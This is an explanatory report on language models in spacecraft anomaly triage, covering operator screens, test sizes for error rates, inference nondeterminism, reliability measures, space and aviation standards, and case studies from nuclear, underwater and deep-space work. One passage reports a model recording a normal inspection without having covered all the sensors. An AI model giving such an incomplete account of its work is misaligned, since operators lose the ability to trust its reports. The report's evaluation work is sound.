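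People can easily miss that a sign of a fault is absent if they don't know to expect it. On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the International Space Station indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking into the station, and the crew isolated themselves in the Russian segment. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) recounts that controllers traced the alarm to a false indication from a data unit because the other signs of a leak were absent. Restarting the unit cleared the alarm, and measurements found no ammonia.

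The proposal also conflicts with Di and colleagues' principle that people must keep responsibility for the spacecraft. If a junior operator can't tell a right branch from a wrong one, their approval is recorded but provides very little protection.

Conversation also saves less labour than suggested. A person asking one question a minute could check 480 satellites in an eight-hour shift, so checking 42,000 satellites once would take about 88 shifts. A constellation of that size needs software that runs the tree automatically and shows people only the exceptions. But the tree or the readings may be wrong in those cases, so the staff who handle them need more understanding than the average check requires.

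They don't all have to be senior experts, though. For this power system, a few relations would expose many wrong branches:

- The panels can't charge the packs in shadow.
- "No task" means that all the load currents are near zero.
- The packs discharge in joint supply and in discharge, and take in current in every charging state.
- Healthy packs charge at similar rates.

A junior could learn these in an afternoon. Code can test them too, but a person still has to decide what a failed test means and whether something outside the telemetry explains it. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) proposes that, as practice, operators watch an autonomous system respond to data from past missions and judge its behaviour. Trainers could add runs with deliberately wrong branches and ask trainees to name the work condition before showing them the system's answer.

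### What the screen should show

The main screen can be short if it contains the right things. For the charging run, it might look like this, with an invented satellite and invented times:

```
SAT-0417    Readings 10:15:00 to 10:15:59, received 10:52
CONSTANT-VOLTAGE CHARGING, sunlight, no task

Closest call   Step 4, pack 4: charging at 0.123 A
               threshold 0.100 A, margin 0.023 A
Cross-checks   4 of 4 agree
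Inspection     33 of 33 sensors compared, 0 outside limits
Known to staff No planned tests or sensor faults entered
```

The first line prevents an operator from mistaking old readings for live ones. Listing the closest call, which is the step with the smallest margin relative to its tolerance, saves the operator from searching the whole path for it. The counts reveal omissions, which people are bad at noticing. If the model had skipped seven sensors, the line would read "26 of 33".

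The last line is for information that the telemetry doesn't contain. Operators should fill it in before the result appears, so that seeing it can't discourage them from using what they know. Chen and colleagues suggest research on systems that prompt operators for such knowledge before making a recommendation.

Operators should be able to open the full path through the decision tree, with a table of readings for each step, in one click. The model's thinking text can stay in the log, since it is long and harder to check than the readings. Any sentences the model adds should use neutral wording, without "clearly" or "definitely".

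Most results need no further attention. The screen should demand a second look in cases such as these:

| Trigger | Example | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Readings contradict the result | Panels at 0 V while the packs charge | Decide which reading is doubtful, or call a specialist |
| Evidence is missing | Only 26 of 33 sensors compared | Obtain the other readings or mark the result as incomplete |
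| Result contradicts the schedule | "No task" while the camera should be working | Compare the load currents with the planned task |
| A value stays near a threshold | A pack remains at about 0.1 A for longer than in a normal charge | Look at the trend and compare the packs |
| A command depends on the result | Staff plan to isolate a battery pack | Work out the state from the readings before seeing the result |

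The threshold trigger must fire only after an unusually long delay, because each battery's current passes through 0.1 A during every full charge, perhaps fifteen times a day. With 10,000 satellites, a screen that flagged every reading near the threshold could produce 150,000 warnings a day.

A second look should also require more than a click on "confirm". *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that interfaces that force people to think before they accept advice can reduce overreliance, although they take more effort. HospiMedica's report of the *Nature Medicine* study recommends that users commit to their own view first. That may not be enough, because the displayed reasoning still swayed Chen and colleagues' participants after they had done so. It would be safer to ask the operator for a fact that the result depends on, such as whether the packs are charging or discharging, and to show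 the readings without the model's explanation.

The software should flag no more results for a second look than the staff can review. If each review takes two minutes and the software checks 10,000 satellites once a day, flagging 1 percent of results creates a little over three hours of work a day, and flagging 10 percent creates 33. Operators with that many warnings would soon be dismissing them without reading them carefully.

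## Testing the system before relying on it

The number of results that staff should review depends on how often the system is wrong. A test without errors sets an upper limit on the error rate but can't prove that it is zero.

### The limit after fifty correct answers

Suppose the system has the same chance e of a wrong result on every task, and the tasks are independent. It then gets n tasks right in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out every error rate at which such a run would have less than a 5 percent chance. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which the chance is exactly 5 percent:

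(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 tasks, the upper limit on the error rate is 5.8 percent. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of tasks, gives 6 percent. A system that got one task in 17 wrong would still pass the Xi'an test about once in 20 attempts.

| Evidence from the Xi'an test | Cases without an error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 50 | 5.8% |
| Steps, probably including skipped ones | 350 | 0.85% |
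| Steps visited, if every path was the longest | 250 | 1.2% |
| Steps visited, if every path was the shortest | 150 | 2.0% |
| Repeat tests | 10 | 26% |

Counting steps gives lower limits on the error rate than counting results, but it adds no evidence about how often the result is right, because a path contains several steps. If every path had three steps, an error rate of 2.0 percent per step would make 5.8 percent of the runs fail, which is the same as the limit for results.

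The 5.8 percent limit may be too low, because the tasks were probably not independent. Two moments from the same charge give the model almost the same problem. If the fifty tasks covered only ten distinct situations, the limit would be 26 percent.

Solving the formula for n gives the size of test that a target requires:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 test cases without an error, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. At 20.3 seconds per case, the thinking time in the joint-supply run, the smaller test takes 17 hours and the larger one 70 days, unless several copies of the model run in parallel.

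A test can allow for one error if the team plans for it from the start, but the team would then need about 4,740 cases to show the same error rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team changes the prompt to fix the error, it has a new system and must start counting again.

### What the error rate means for a fleet

If an operator classifies each of 1,000 satellites 15 times a day, about once per orbit, it gets 15,000 results a day.

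| Error rate | Error-free cases needed to show it | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 50 | 870 a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15 a day |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 | 1 a week |

The true error rate of SpaceHMchat may be far below 5.8 percent, but an operator who has only the fifty results can't tell which row applies. If each wrong result wastes ten hours of work, the error rate in the middle row would waste 150 hours a day, the full working day of about 19 people. Larger fleets need even lower error rates. OneWeb plans 6,372 satellites, according to Di and colleagues, and on the same schedule an error rate of just 0.001 percent would produce about one wrong result a day.

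### Why random tests miss rare faults

If engineers draw test tasks at random from normal operation, they can estimate the average error rate, but they will see few rare situations. Suppose a stuck sensor affects one set of readings in 10,000 and the model always gets those wrong. A random test of 2,995 tasks has a 74 percent chance of containing no such case. The system would pass, then give one or two wrong results a day across the fleet. The errors would probably keep coming from the same few satellites until somebody noticed.

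*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends testing typical conditions first, then concentrating on the boundaries where failures become more likely or more severe. The idea comes from accelerated testing, in which engineers stress a product to find its faults sooner. For an AI system, the stress might be errors in the input, a tool that stops responding or many more tasks.

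ECSS, the European body that writes common standards for space projects, gives similar advice. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) suggests measuring performance separately on the most important inputs or on the operating conditions that cause the most trouble.

A test full of hard cases makes the system look worse than it will be in use. To estimate the overall rate, engineers can weight each group by how often it occurs. Suppose that 95 percent of readings are clear and 5 percent are near a threshold. A test of 2,995 clear cases and 299 near a threshold, all without an error, limits the two error rates to 0.1 and 1 percent. The overall limit is then

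0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.145%

The confidence in this figure is at least 90 percent rather than 95, because either of the two limits could be too low.

### A test set for the seven-step tree

The test set below is for the repaired tree, which has tolerances and "cannot decide" exits. It should be used once engineers have also added similar tolerances to steps 1 and 6, and a rule that compares the panel voltage with the battery currents.

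| What varies | Example | Right answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work condition | 20 recorded windows for each of the seven results | The state that the platform was in | 140 |
| Distance from a threshold | Load 2 at 0.44, 0.46, 0.54 or 0.56 A, other loads at zero | No task, cannot decide, cannot decide, task running | 56 |
| Distance from a sensor limit | Battery current at 0.49 or 0.51 A, limit 0.50 A | Inspection normal, inspection failed | 132 |
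| Sensor fault | Panel voltage stuck at 0 V while the packs charge | Readings contradict each other, no state | 693 |
| Change within the window | Spacecraft enters shadow after 30 of 60 seconds, with load 1 running | Two segments, the second in discharge | 30 |

The counts come from the structure of the tree. Fourteen comparisons can affect the state: the panel voltage at step 1, three loads each at steps 2 and 6, the power balance at step 3, and three packs each at steps 4 and 5. Each comparison has a tolerance with two edges, and testing a value on either side of each edge gives four cases per comparison. Each of the 33 sensors has an upper and a lower limit, and testing a value on either side of each limit gives 132 cases. Each sensor can also lose its readings, stick at zero or at its last value, in any of the seven states. The last row covers ten common changes of state, each placed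 near the start, middle or end of the window.

Many of the sensor faults should not change the reported state. For example, none of the six questions that determine the state depends on the temperature of load 3. If that sensor sticks at its last value and the system then reports "cannot decide", that is a mistake, just as it would be to overlook a dead panel voltage sensor.

Engineers should ask about each of the 1,051 sets of readings in five different ways, for example with the time given loosely ("around quarter past ten"), in each language the staff use, and with a hint that suggests the wrong state. The 5,255 questions would take about 30 hours at 20.3 seconds each.

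#### Where the right answers come from

A program that runs the decision tree can supply almost all the right answers for the test cases within seconds, and engineers only need to check a sample by hand. They can also generate new cases for every test, so that nobody can tune the prompt to a fixed set.

The program can't reveal a mistake in the tree, however, so the right answers for the 140 recorded windows should come from the schedule the team ran on the platform. A person should also review every disagreement between the model and the answer key, since either could be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Without a review, a team might reject a good model or, worse, adjust the prompt until the model reproduced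 the answer key's errors.

The prompt template from Di and colleagues has space for a few worked examples. Engineers have to keep these examples, and other readings from the same minutes, out of the test set, or the model could answer correctly by imitating the examples. The ECSS handbook warns about differences between test sensors and operational ones. The Xi'an readings come from laboratory equipment, so a test for a real satellite should add the noise, gaps and ageing that its sensors are likely to have.

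If a program runs the tree during operation too, these readings test only the program, which can work through them in seconds. The model then needs a different test, with a list of requests and the correct satellite and time for each. The list should include requests that nobody can resolve, such as a time with no data or a satellite number that doesn't exist.

### Different outputs from the same input

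To make a language model's answers repeatable, engineers would first try setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one. Outputs can still vary, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to the server.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can affect a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up huge numbers of products for every token. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the chips split up these sums. The same question may therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is.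 If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one ranks higher, and all the text that follows may change too.

Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B, the larger of the models behind SpaceHMchat. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

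They then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model. The serving software SGLang also has a deterministic mode. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), tests of 50 trials each produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode, but only one in the deterministic mode.

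Most of this variation is harmless for a spacecraft tree, since "sunlight" and "sunlit area" mean the same thing. It matters when the model is nearly undecided between yes and no, for example because a current is near a threshold or the wording is ambiguous. Deterministic serving makes the answer repeatable in these cases, but not necessarily correct.

#### When to test again

Thinking Machines point out that even deterministic software may give different results on another type of chip or with another version of the underlying libraries. Pan and colleagues call for retesting every affected part whenever the prompt, model, tools or workflow change, because the earlier evidence applied to the old configuration. The ECSS handbook gives the same advice for a model that has been compressed to run faster. An operator who runs an open model on local computers might want to compress it, but the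 compressed model would be a different system from the one that passed the tests.

The most efficient way to test a change is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine every difference in their outputs. A new version could fix ten errors and introduce ten others without changing the average accuracy.

Operators who use a remote model may not know when its provider changes the serving software, so they should also run a short test every day. A test of 200 cases has an 87 percent chance of catching at least one error if the error rate has risen to 1 percent. Deterministic serving makes the daily test much more sensitive, because the outputs should match the previous day's exactly and any difference indicates that something in the set-up has changed.

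### Measures of reliability for AI agents

Measures for such tests already exist in recent work on AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve measures for four properties taken from safety engineering. The table gives a simplified version of one measure for each property.

| Property | Measure | Test for the spacecraft tree |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed | Ask about the same readings five times |
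| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 | Reword the question, rename channels or make the data tool fail |
| Predictability | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one | Ask the model how confident it is in each result |
| Safety | 1 minus the chance of breaking a rule times the average severity | Count answers that could lead to a harmful command |

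The consistency score is 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do. It is also 1 if all five fail, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. Five runs are too few to reliably detect rare differences. If one run in 100 gives a different result, all five will agree 95 percent of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction and made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time. Accuracy improved considerably over that period, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on customer-service tasks, which have a clear structure, and almost absent on open-ended research tasks. A decision tree has even more structure, which is a reason to expect better results.

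Most models performed well when tools failed or data formats changed, but many did worse when only the wording of the instruction changed. This supports phrasing every question in five ways. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have released stronger ones since, so an operator would have to test the current model rather than rely on these scores.

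Recent models stated their confidence more accurately on average, but on the open-ended tasks they were no better at giving lower confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. An operator needs that second ability to choose which results to review. For the spacecraft tree, the distance between a reading and its threshold is probably a better warning sign than the model's stated confidence. Engineers can compare the two by pairing every right result with every wrong one, then counting how often the right result has the larger distance and how often it has the higher confidence.

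A team also has to define failure before it starts counting failures. Pan and colleagues count a right answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and a justified refusal to answer as a success. By this standard, the joint-supply run from Xi'an would be at least doubtful, since the model recorded a normal inspection without covering all the sensors. Pan and colleagues also want researchers to state the conditions each reliability figure applies to, such as the type of satellite, the sensors and the kinds of question.

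*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, separates accidental disturbances from deliberate attacks, such as text that tricks an agent into doing an unauthorised task. The survey is relevant here mainly for mixed trees, in which the model reads notes or emails that somebody else wrote.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation typically requires the probability of a catastrophic event to be below one in a billion per flight hour. By the same reasoning as before, a test that could show this would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 342 years.

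Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They also showed that someone who initially treats every error rate as equally likely should give a system that has completed n tasks without an error only about an even chance of completing the next n without one. For SpaceHMchat, that means about an even chance of another fifty correct results in a row.

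Recognising a work condition on the ground doesn't require an error rate as low as one in a billion. But even one in 100,000 takes a lot of testing to show if the model works alone. Using ordinary code alongside the model can reduce what needs to be shown by testing.

Suppose that the model is wrong in at most 0.1 percent of cases and a check in code misses at most 1 percent of those errors. The share of results that are wrong and pass the check is then at most

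0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

If the model answers 2,995 test cases without an error, its error rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. If the check catches all of 299 wrong answers, it misses fewer than 1 in 100, also with 95 percent confidence. Together, these results show with at least 90 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases produce an undetected error. This approach needs 3,294 cases, while testing the whole system directly would need about 300,000.

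The calculation is valid only if the 299 invented errors resemble the mistakes the model makes. A check might catch all 299 and still miss the real mistakes, for instance because the programmer and the model both misread the same sentence in the tree. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. They cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

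If code determines the state, engineers only need to test how well the model identifies the satellite and the time. Butler and Finelli's argument was about ordinary software, so it applies to this code too. But the program for this tree is so short that engineers can reason about all possible inputs instead of testing only a sample.

### What space and aviation guidance asks for

The ECSS handbook makes almost the same distinction between code and models. People write the rules of a rule-based system, so engineers can inspect and test it under the normal software standards. These include *ECSS-E-ST-40C Rev.1 – Software* (2025), which covers software both on the ground and on board. Machine learning needs additional verification, as does any rule-based system whose logic is hard to describe as a decision tree. A program that runs the power-system tree would therefore fall under the normal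 standards, but a language model that runs the same tree would need the additional verification.

The handbook recommends a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list every way each component could fail, such as too little input, a value out of range or a late answer, and trace the effect on the whole system. If a failure could be severe, they can put the model inside a "safety cage", which is software or hardware that steps in before a bad output does damage. The handbook's example is a lunar lander whose model estimates the distance to the ground. A conventional algorithm estimates it in parallel, and if the two estimates differ too much, fixed rules determine which one controls the engines. The handbook advises against using one machine-learning component to make up for the failures of another, because both could fail for the same reason.

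Much of the handbook assumes that a team trains its own model on its own data, so its advice on collecting training data is of little use to an operator who downloads a finished language model and writes a prompt. The handbook is also guidance rather than requirements. When ECSS published it in late 2024, neither the European Space Agency (ESA) nor other space agencies had finished standards for qualifying AI, so each project had to set its own.

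A binding European standard may follow. As of October 2025, a chart of the ECSS standards system lists a new standard for machine learning software, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C (ECSS, 2025). An ESA research project is also testing verification methods on three applications, including anomaly detection in satellite telemetry.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much authority they have, although its rules don't apply to spacecraft. According to EASA's presentation of the second issue of its guidance, a Level 1 system assists a person, while a Level 2 system works alongside people and may make decisions under their oversight. SpaceHMchat would be Level 1 when it gives work-condition answers, since an operator decides what to do with them. A proposed third issue extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and to symbolic AI, which includes expert systems.

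EASA is also developing formal rules. On 10 November 2025, it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA drafted the specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described its approach as centred on people, based on risk and covering a system's whole life.

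The ECSS scheme also bases the amount of verification on the consequences of a failure. Software falls into four categories from A, the most critical, to D, and the machine learning handbook excludes category A. The system would belong in D if a wrong work condition could at worst waste some time, and in B if staff relied on it to isolate a battery pack and a mistake could end the mission. An independent safeguard that meets the standards can lower the category from B to C. An operational procedure may count as such a safeguard, for example a rule that staff work out the state from the readings before they send the command.

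## Where language models fail in spacecraft and other safety-critical diagnosis

A decision tree specifies the possible answers and where to look for them. The model has neither when an operator asks what has broken or what to do about it. SpaceHMchat was less accurate at locating faults than at recognising work conditions. The models in ATSADBench did little better than chance when given many channels at once, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer JFTA-Bench cases as the number of faults grew.

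These tests used different models and data, so the differences between their results don't measure the effect of removing the decision tree. Experiments on a nuclear plant, an underwater vehicle and distant spacecraft show more clearly what causes the mistakes.

### Tracing faults through a model of a nuclear plant

In a nuclear plant, the auxiliary feedwater system supplies emergency cooling water to the steam generators. Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2025), in *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer questions about a simplified version of this system. Their framework relies on a map of what the equipment must achieve. One overall goal depends on four functions, and below them are nine subfunctions, 19 components and 39 conditions for success. Thirty-three AND and OR gates connect the levels.

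When an engineer asks what happens if a storage tank fails, GPT-4 works out what kind of question it is, picks a tool and passes on the name of the tank. Code does the calculation. For each component, it adds up the possible states:

P(success) = sum of P(success in a state) × P(that state, given the data)

In an invented example, sensors indicate an 80 percent chance that one tank has failed. A healthy tank performs its function 99 percent of the time, and a failed one 5 percent. The tank's chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.238. The plant needs all three tanks, so if the other two are healthy and the tanks are independent, the group's chance of success is 0.238 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.233. The code continues this calculation up to the overall goal and marks every function whose chance of success falls below a set limit.

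Marandi and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same 60 questions five times. On average, it chose the right method and gave it the right input for 58 of them, so about 10 of the 300 requests went wrong. GPT-4 misinterpreted these requests rather than miscalculating, since it did none of the arithmetic for the fault questions. The team had trained it on similar questions, and the test used typical expert phrasing, so vaguer questions would probably cause more errors.

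GPT-4 also drew the map from a written description of the plant, and mistakes in the map are more dangerous. On average, it got 2.2 of the 33 gates wrong. If it put an OR gate above the three tanks instead of an AND gate, the chance of success in the example would rise from 23 to 99.99 percent. The plant would look safe even though all the later calculations were correct. Marandi and colleagues warn that a single missing element can break the chain of reasoning even when average accuracy is high, and they want experts to review every map.

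### Triage charts, checklists and emergency procedures

A medical triage flowchart is the closest everyday match to the power-system tree. It uses fixed yes/no questions to assign a level of urgency. The branching is just as simple, but the input is harder to interpret. A battery current is a number, whereas a patient may say that their chest "feels a bit tight", and somebody has to decide whether that counts as chest pain. A language model is useful here because a threshold can't make that decision. Code could still pick the next question, as a step server does.

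A pilot using aviation checklists has to choose the right one, change something in the cockpit and confirm that the aircraft responded. In a nuclear emergency, the readings also keep changing while operators work through the procedure, and a new reading can require them to switch to another one. SpaceHMchat gets a fixed set of readings and changes nothing on the spacecraft. Its fifty correct results are therefore relevant to the branching in a triage chart, but they provide very little evidence about whether a language model can act and check the response, or follow a procedure as readings change.

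A test of triage would have to score separately whether the model understood each patient's reply and whether it then took the right branch. Otherwise, engineers might mistake a misunderstood reply for an error in following the flowchart and try to fix it by rewriting the chart.

### One hidden fault in 480 simulated dives

Underwater vehicles, like many spacecraft, spend long periods out of contact with people. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, 2026) describes a simulated vehicle steered by ordinary software, which calls a language model only when the vehicle behaves abnormally. The model receives the sensor history and an engineering reference, ranks the possible causes, decides whether to continue or abort, and writes a new mission file. Code validates the file before the vehicle carries it out.

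The fault was always a forward shift in the vehicle's centre of gravity, which pushed the nose down. This happened on a real vehicle when a battery shifted. The elevator, a fin that controls pitch, could compensate for a shift of 0.5 cm, but with a shift of 5 cm it reached its 30-degree stop and the vehicle went too deep. The right decision was therefore to continue after a small shift and abort after a large one.

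Halba and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and three smaller models that can run on a single graphics card. They tested each model on both shifts, during descent and during level cruise, with three versions of the prompt, and ran each combination ten times. The ranges in the table cover the three prompts.

| Model | True cause in top three | True cause ranked first | Continued after small shift | Aborted after large shift |
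|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85–90% | 43–75% | 55 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 60–78% | 20–30% | 3 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30–42% | 8–13% | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10–28% | 0–5% | 24 of 60 | 52 of 60 |

A good diagnosis often didn't lead to a good decision. Nemotron was the best of the small models at finding the cause, but it made the right decision in only 57 of 120 runs. Gemma aborted every time, which was the right decision in 60 runs. GPT-OSS found the cause least often but made better decisions than either.

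GPT-5.5 failed to abort in 20 runs, all during descent. A diving vehicle is supposed to point down and get deeper, so the fault was less obvious than in level cruise, where GPT-5.5 aborted correctly in all 30 runs. The team couldn't see GPT-5.5's reasoning, so they couldn't tell whether it had missed the fault or underestimated it.

The small models mostly aborted needlessly, which is wasteful but safe, while GPT-5.5 mostly missed necessary aborts, which is dangerous. Suppose that a needless abort wastes one mission and that losing a vehicle to a missed abort is as bad as wasting L missions. Over its 120 runs, GPT-5.5 would lose the equivalent of 5 + 20L missions, compared with 60 for Gemma, which always aborts. Gemma is therefore the better choice if L is greater than 2.75, at least when small and large shifts are equally common.

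Code could probably have made all these decisions correctly by aborting whenever the elevator stayed at its stop. But only someone who already knew the fault could easily write that rule, and the model is meant to handle faults that nobody predicted. A more general approach would be to calculate in code how much control the vehicle has left and give the model the result. Halba and colleagues recommend this, along with fixed checks on critical decisions.

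#### The domains that the models skipped

The models had to examine eight engineering domains before naming a cause. The table shows how often each small model left one out. The team had switched off Gemma's reasoning, so its figures come from its final answers and may count as omitted some domains that it considered but didn't mention.

| Domain | Nemotron | GPT-OSS | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller thrust | 40% | 46% | 96% |
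| Ocean environment | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| Drag and power | 16% | 9% | 61% |
| Depth control | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Static stability | 3% | 19% | 63% |
| Propulsion | 2% | 6% | 75% |
| Attitude and depth motion | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| Pressure and buoyancy | 1% | 1% | 47% |

The fault was explained by static stability, or how the vehicle's balance affects its pitch. Nemotron reasoned substantively about it in 94 percent of runs and GPT-OSS in 62 percent, which fits their diagnostic scores. With so few models, this is only a hint that following the procedure helps. GPT-OSS did the most calculations, but often after it had already concluded that the elevator was broken. In several runs, Gemma made the cruder mistake of inferring that the elevator wasn't following its commands, although the telemetry showed that it was.

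Nemotron and GPT-OSS most often skipped the checks on propeller thrust and the ocean environment. That did little harm here because the fault lay elsewhere, but a model that skips them could miss a damaged propeller or a strong current. A test that scores only the diagnosis wouldn't reveal the skipped checks until one of those problems came up.

More engineering material didn't reliably help the small models. The amount hardly affected how often GPT-5.5 included the true cause in its top three, but the model ranked that cause first in 75 percent of runs with the fullest reference and 43 percent with the shortest. Anyone who shortens such a prompt to save time should therefore check how often the first answer is correct, as well as the top three.

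### Ten decisions far from Earth

*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models on choosing a response to an anomaly rather than finding its cause. The models read a description of the anomaly, with numbers, the communication delay and the time available, and chose an action from a fixed list. Each model answered ten scenarios, most of them on spacecraft, six times, for a total of 180 calls.

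Llama 3.3 70B chose the right action in eight of the ten scenarios, Qwen3 in six and DeepSeek-V3 in five, by majority vote at the low-randomness setting. Ten scenarios are too few to rank the models reliably. The 95 percent confidence interval for Llama's accuracy runs from 44 to 97 percent.

One scenario involved a swarm of tiny spacecraft near Jupiter whose clocks had drifted. Llama and Qwen both chose to correct the clocks at once, with a stated confidence of 0.92. But the correction takes eight minutes, which uses more observing time than it saves, so the right action was to tolerate the drift. In another scenario, a buoy on a sea of Saturn's moon Titan had 10 percent less power than it needed. DeepSeek consistently chose to continue all of the buoy's scientific work.

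The models' confidence gave almost no warning of errors, averaging 0.84 for right decisions and 0.82 for wrong ones. Repeating the questions wouldn't have exposed the errors either, because at low randomness 98.9 percent of the repeated answers agreed with the majority. Voting among several models, which De Curtò and colleagues recommend, would have given the wrong answer in the clock scenario, because two of the three models were wrong.

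The team also scored a simple rule that always picks the most cautious action. It got none of the ten right. In the underwater test, a similar rule was right half the time. Whether a model seems better than such a rule therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers choose. In a realistic test, caution would need to be correct about as often as it is in real operations.

The calls averaged 1.96 seconds, which the team considers fast enough for a spacecraft. However, that is a cloud service's response time, and a computer on the spacecraft would have to run the model itself.

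### How PHOENIX would block unsafe commands

A wrong answer is much more serious when software acts on it. PHOENIX, Islam and Moraliyage's design for small satellites, handles commands from the ground very differently from repairs on board.

On the ground, six copies of a small language model, each trained for a different role, work through the satellite's health report. One writes the commands, which go to the satellite only after a "safety agent" checks them and a "supervisor agent" approves them. The approval sequence doesn't include a person, and both agents share a base model, so they may miss the same mistakes. The plan is to train the safety agent on tables of constraints, which code could enforce directly and without exceptions.

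The satellite can repair itself without any of these checks. It converts the description of a fault into a list of numbers and compares it with those of past faults. If the similarity is at least 0.92, it applies the repair stored for that past fault. Otherwise, the onboard model works out a new repair, which the satellite applies and then stores. The published algorithm doesn't test whether the repair worked before storing it, so the satellite could apply a bad repair again on the next orbit.

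Faults with similar descriptions can also need different repairs. "Pack 2 supplies no current" and "pack 3 supplies no current" are almost the same sentence, but if the satellite isolated pack 2 because pack 3 had failed, it would lose both. In a simulation with 118 recorded anomalies, about 62 percent matched an earlier one after the first 30 days. That shows how much computing the stored repairs might save, but the simulation didn't check whether the old repair would have suited the new fault.

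Islam and Moraliyage have not yet trained the onboard model, so they have no results on how many unsafe commands the design would stop. Some of the proposed repairs, such as switching to a backup sensor, are easy to reverse. A safer version would use code to restrict the satellite to a short list of such repairs and make it wait for ground controllers before attempting any others.

### Language models in mission control today

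Space agencies already use language models in operations, mostly to help people find and explain information. ESA describes an assistant that helps flight controllers look for the root causes of anomalies and lists it as operational on two missions. In May 2025, *Artificial Intelligence for mission operations automation roadmap* (De Canio, Ntagiou and colleagues) reported that more than half the missions at ESA's operations centre had adopted a separate search tool that gathers information from several systems. An AI assistant for classifying incidents was running as a beta product there and at the German Space Operations Center.

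EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, is keeping language models further from live spacecraft. *A Scalable Architecture for Integrating AI and Non-AI Agents* (Feiteirinha, Vicente and Palladino, 2025) calls the use of AI in mission control systems "virtually non-existent" and gives three main reasons. Engineers can't easily verify a learned model to the standard they require of ordinary software, older control systems use protocols that modern AI tools don't support, and many procedures assume that a person decides at critical points. EUMETSAT is therefore starting with maintenance, where a model can run a satellite simulator from plain-language instructions. Early tests suggest this could cut the time to reproduce an anomaly from days to hours.

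More ambitious uses are at an earlier stage. Campanelli and Hiebl (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, published a concept for language-model agents in *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*. *Towards Natural Language Assistants in Human Spaceflight Operations* (Hartmann, Schefels and colleagues, 2026), a talk by German and ESA staff, was on the programme of a space congress in October 2026.

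Researchers working with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) have studied its Deep Space Network, the antennas used to communicate with distant spacecraft. *Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems* (Chou, Locke and Soldan, 2025) describes a system in which specialised programs detect anomalies and a language model writes the explanations. *A Transformer-Based Deep Learning Approach to Anomaly Detection* (Yermakov, Yun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division. Both arrangements avoid the open-ended search through many channels that went badly in ATSADBench.

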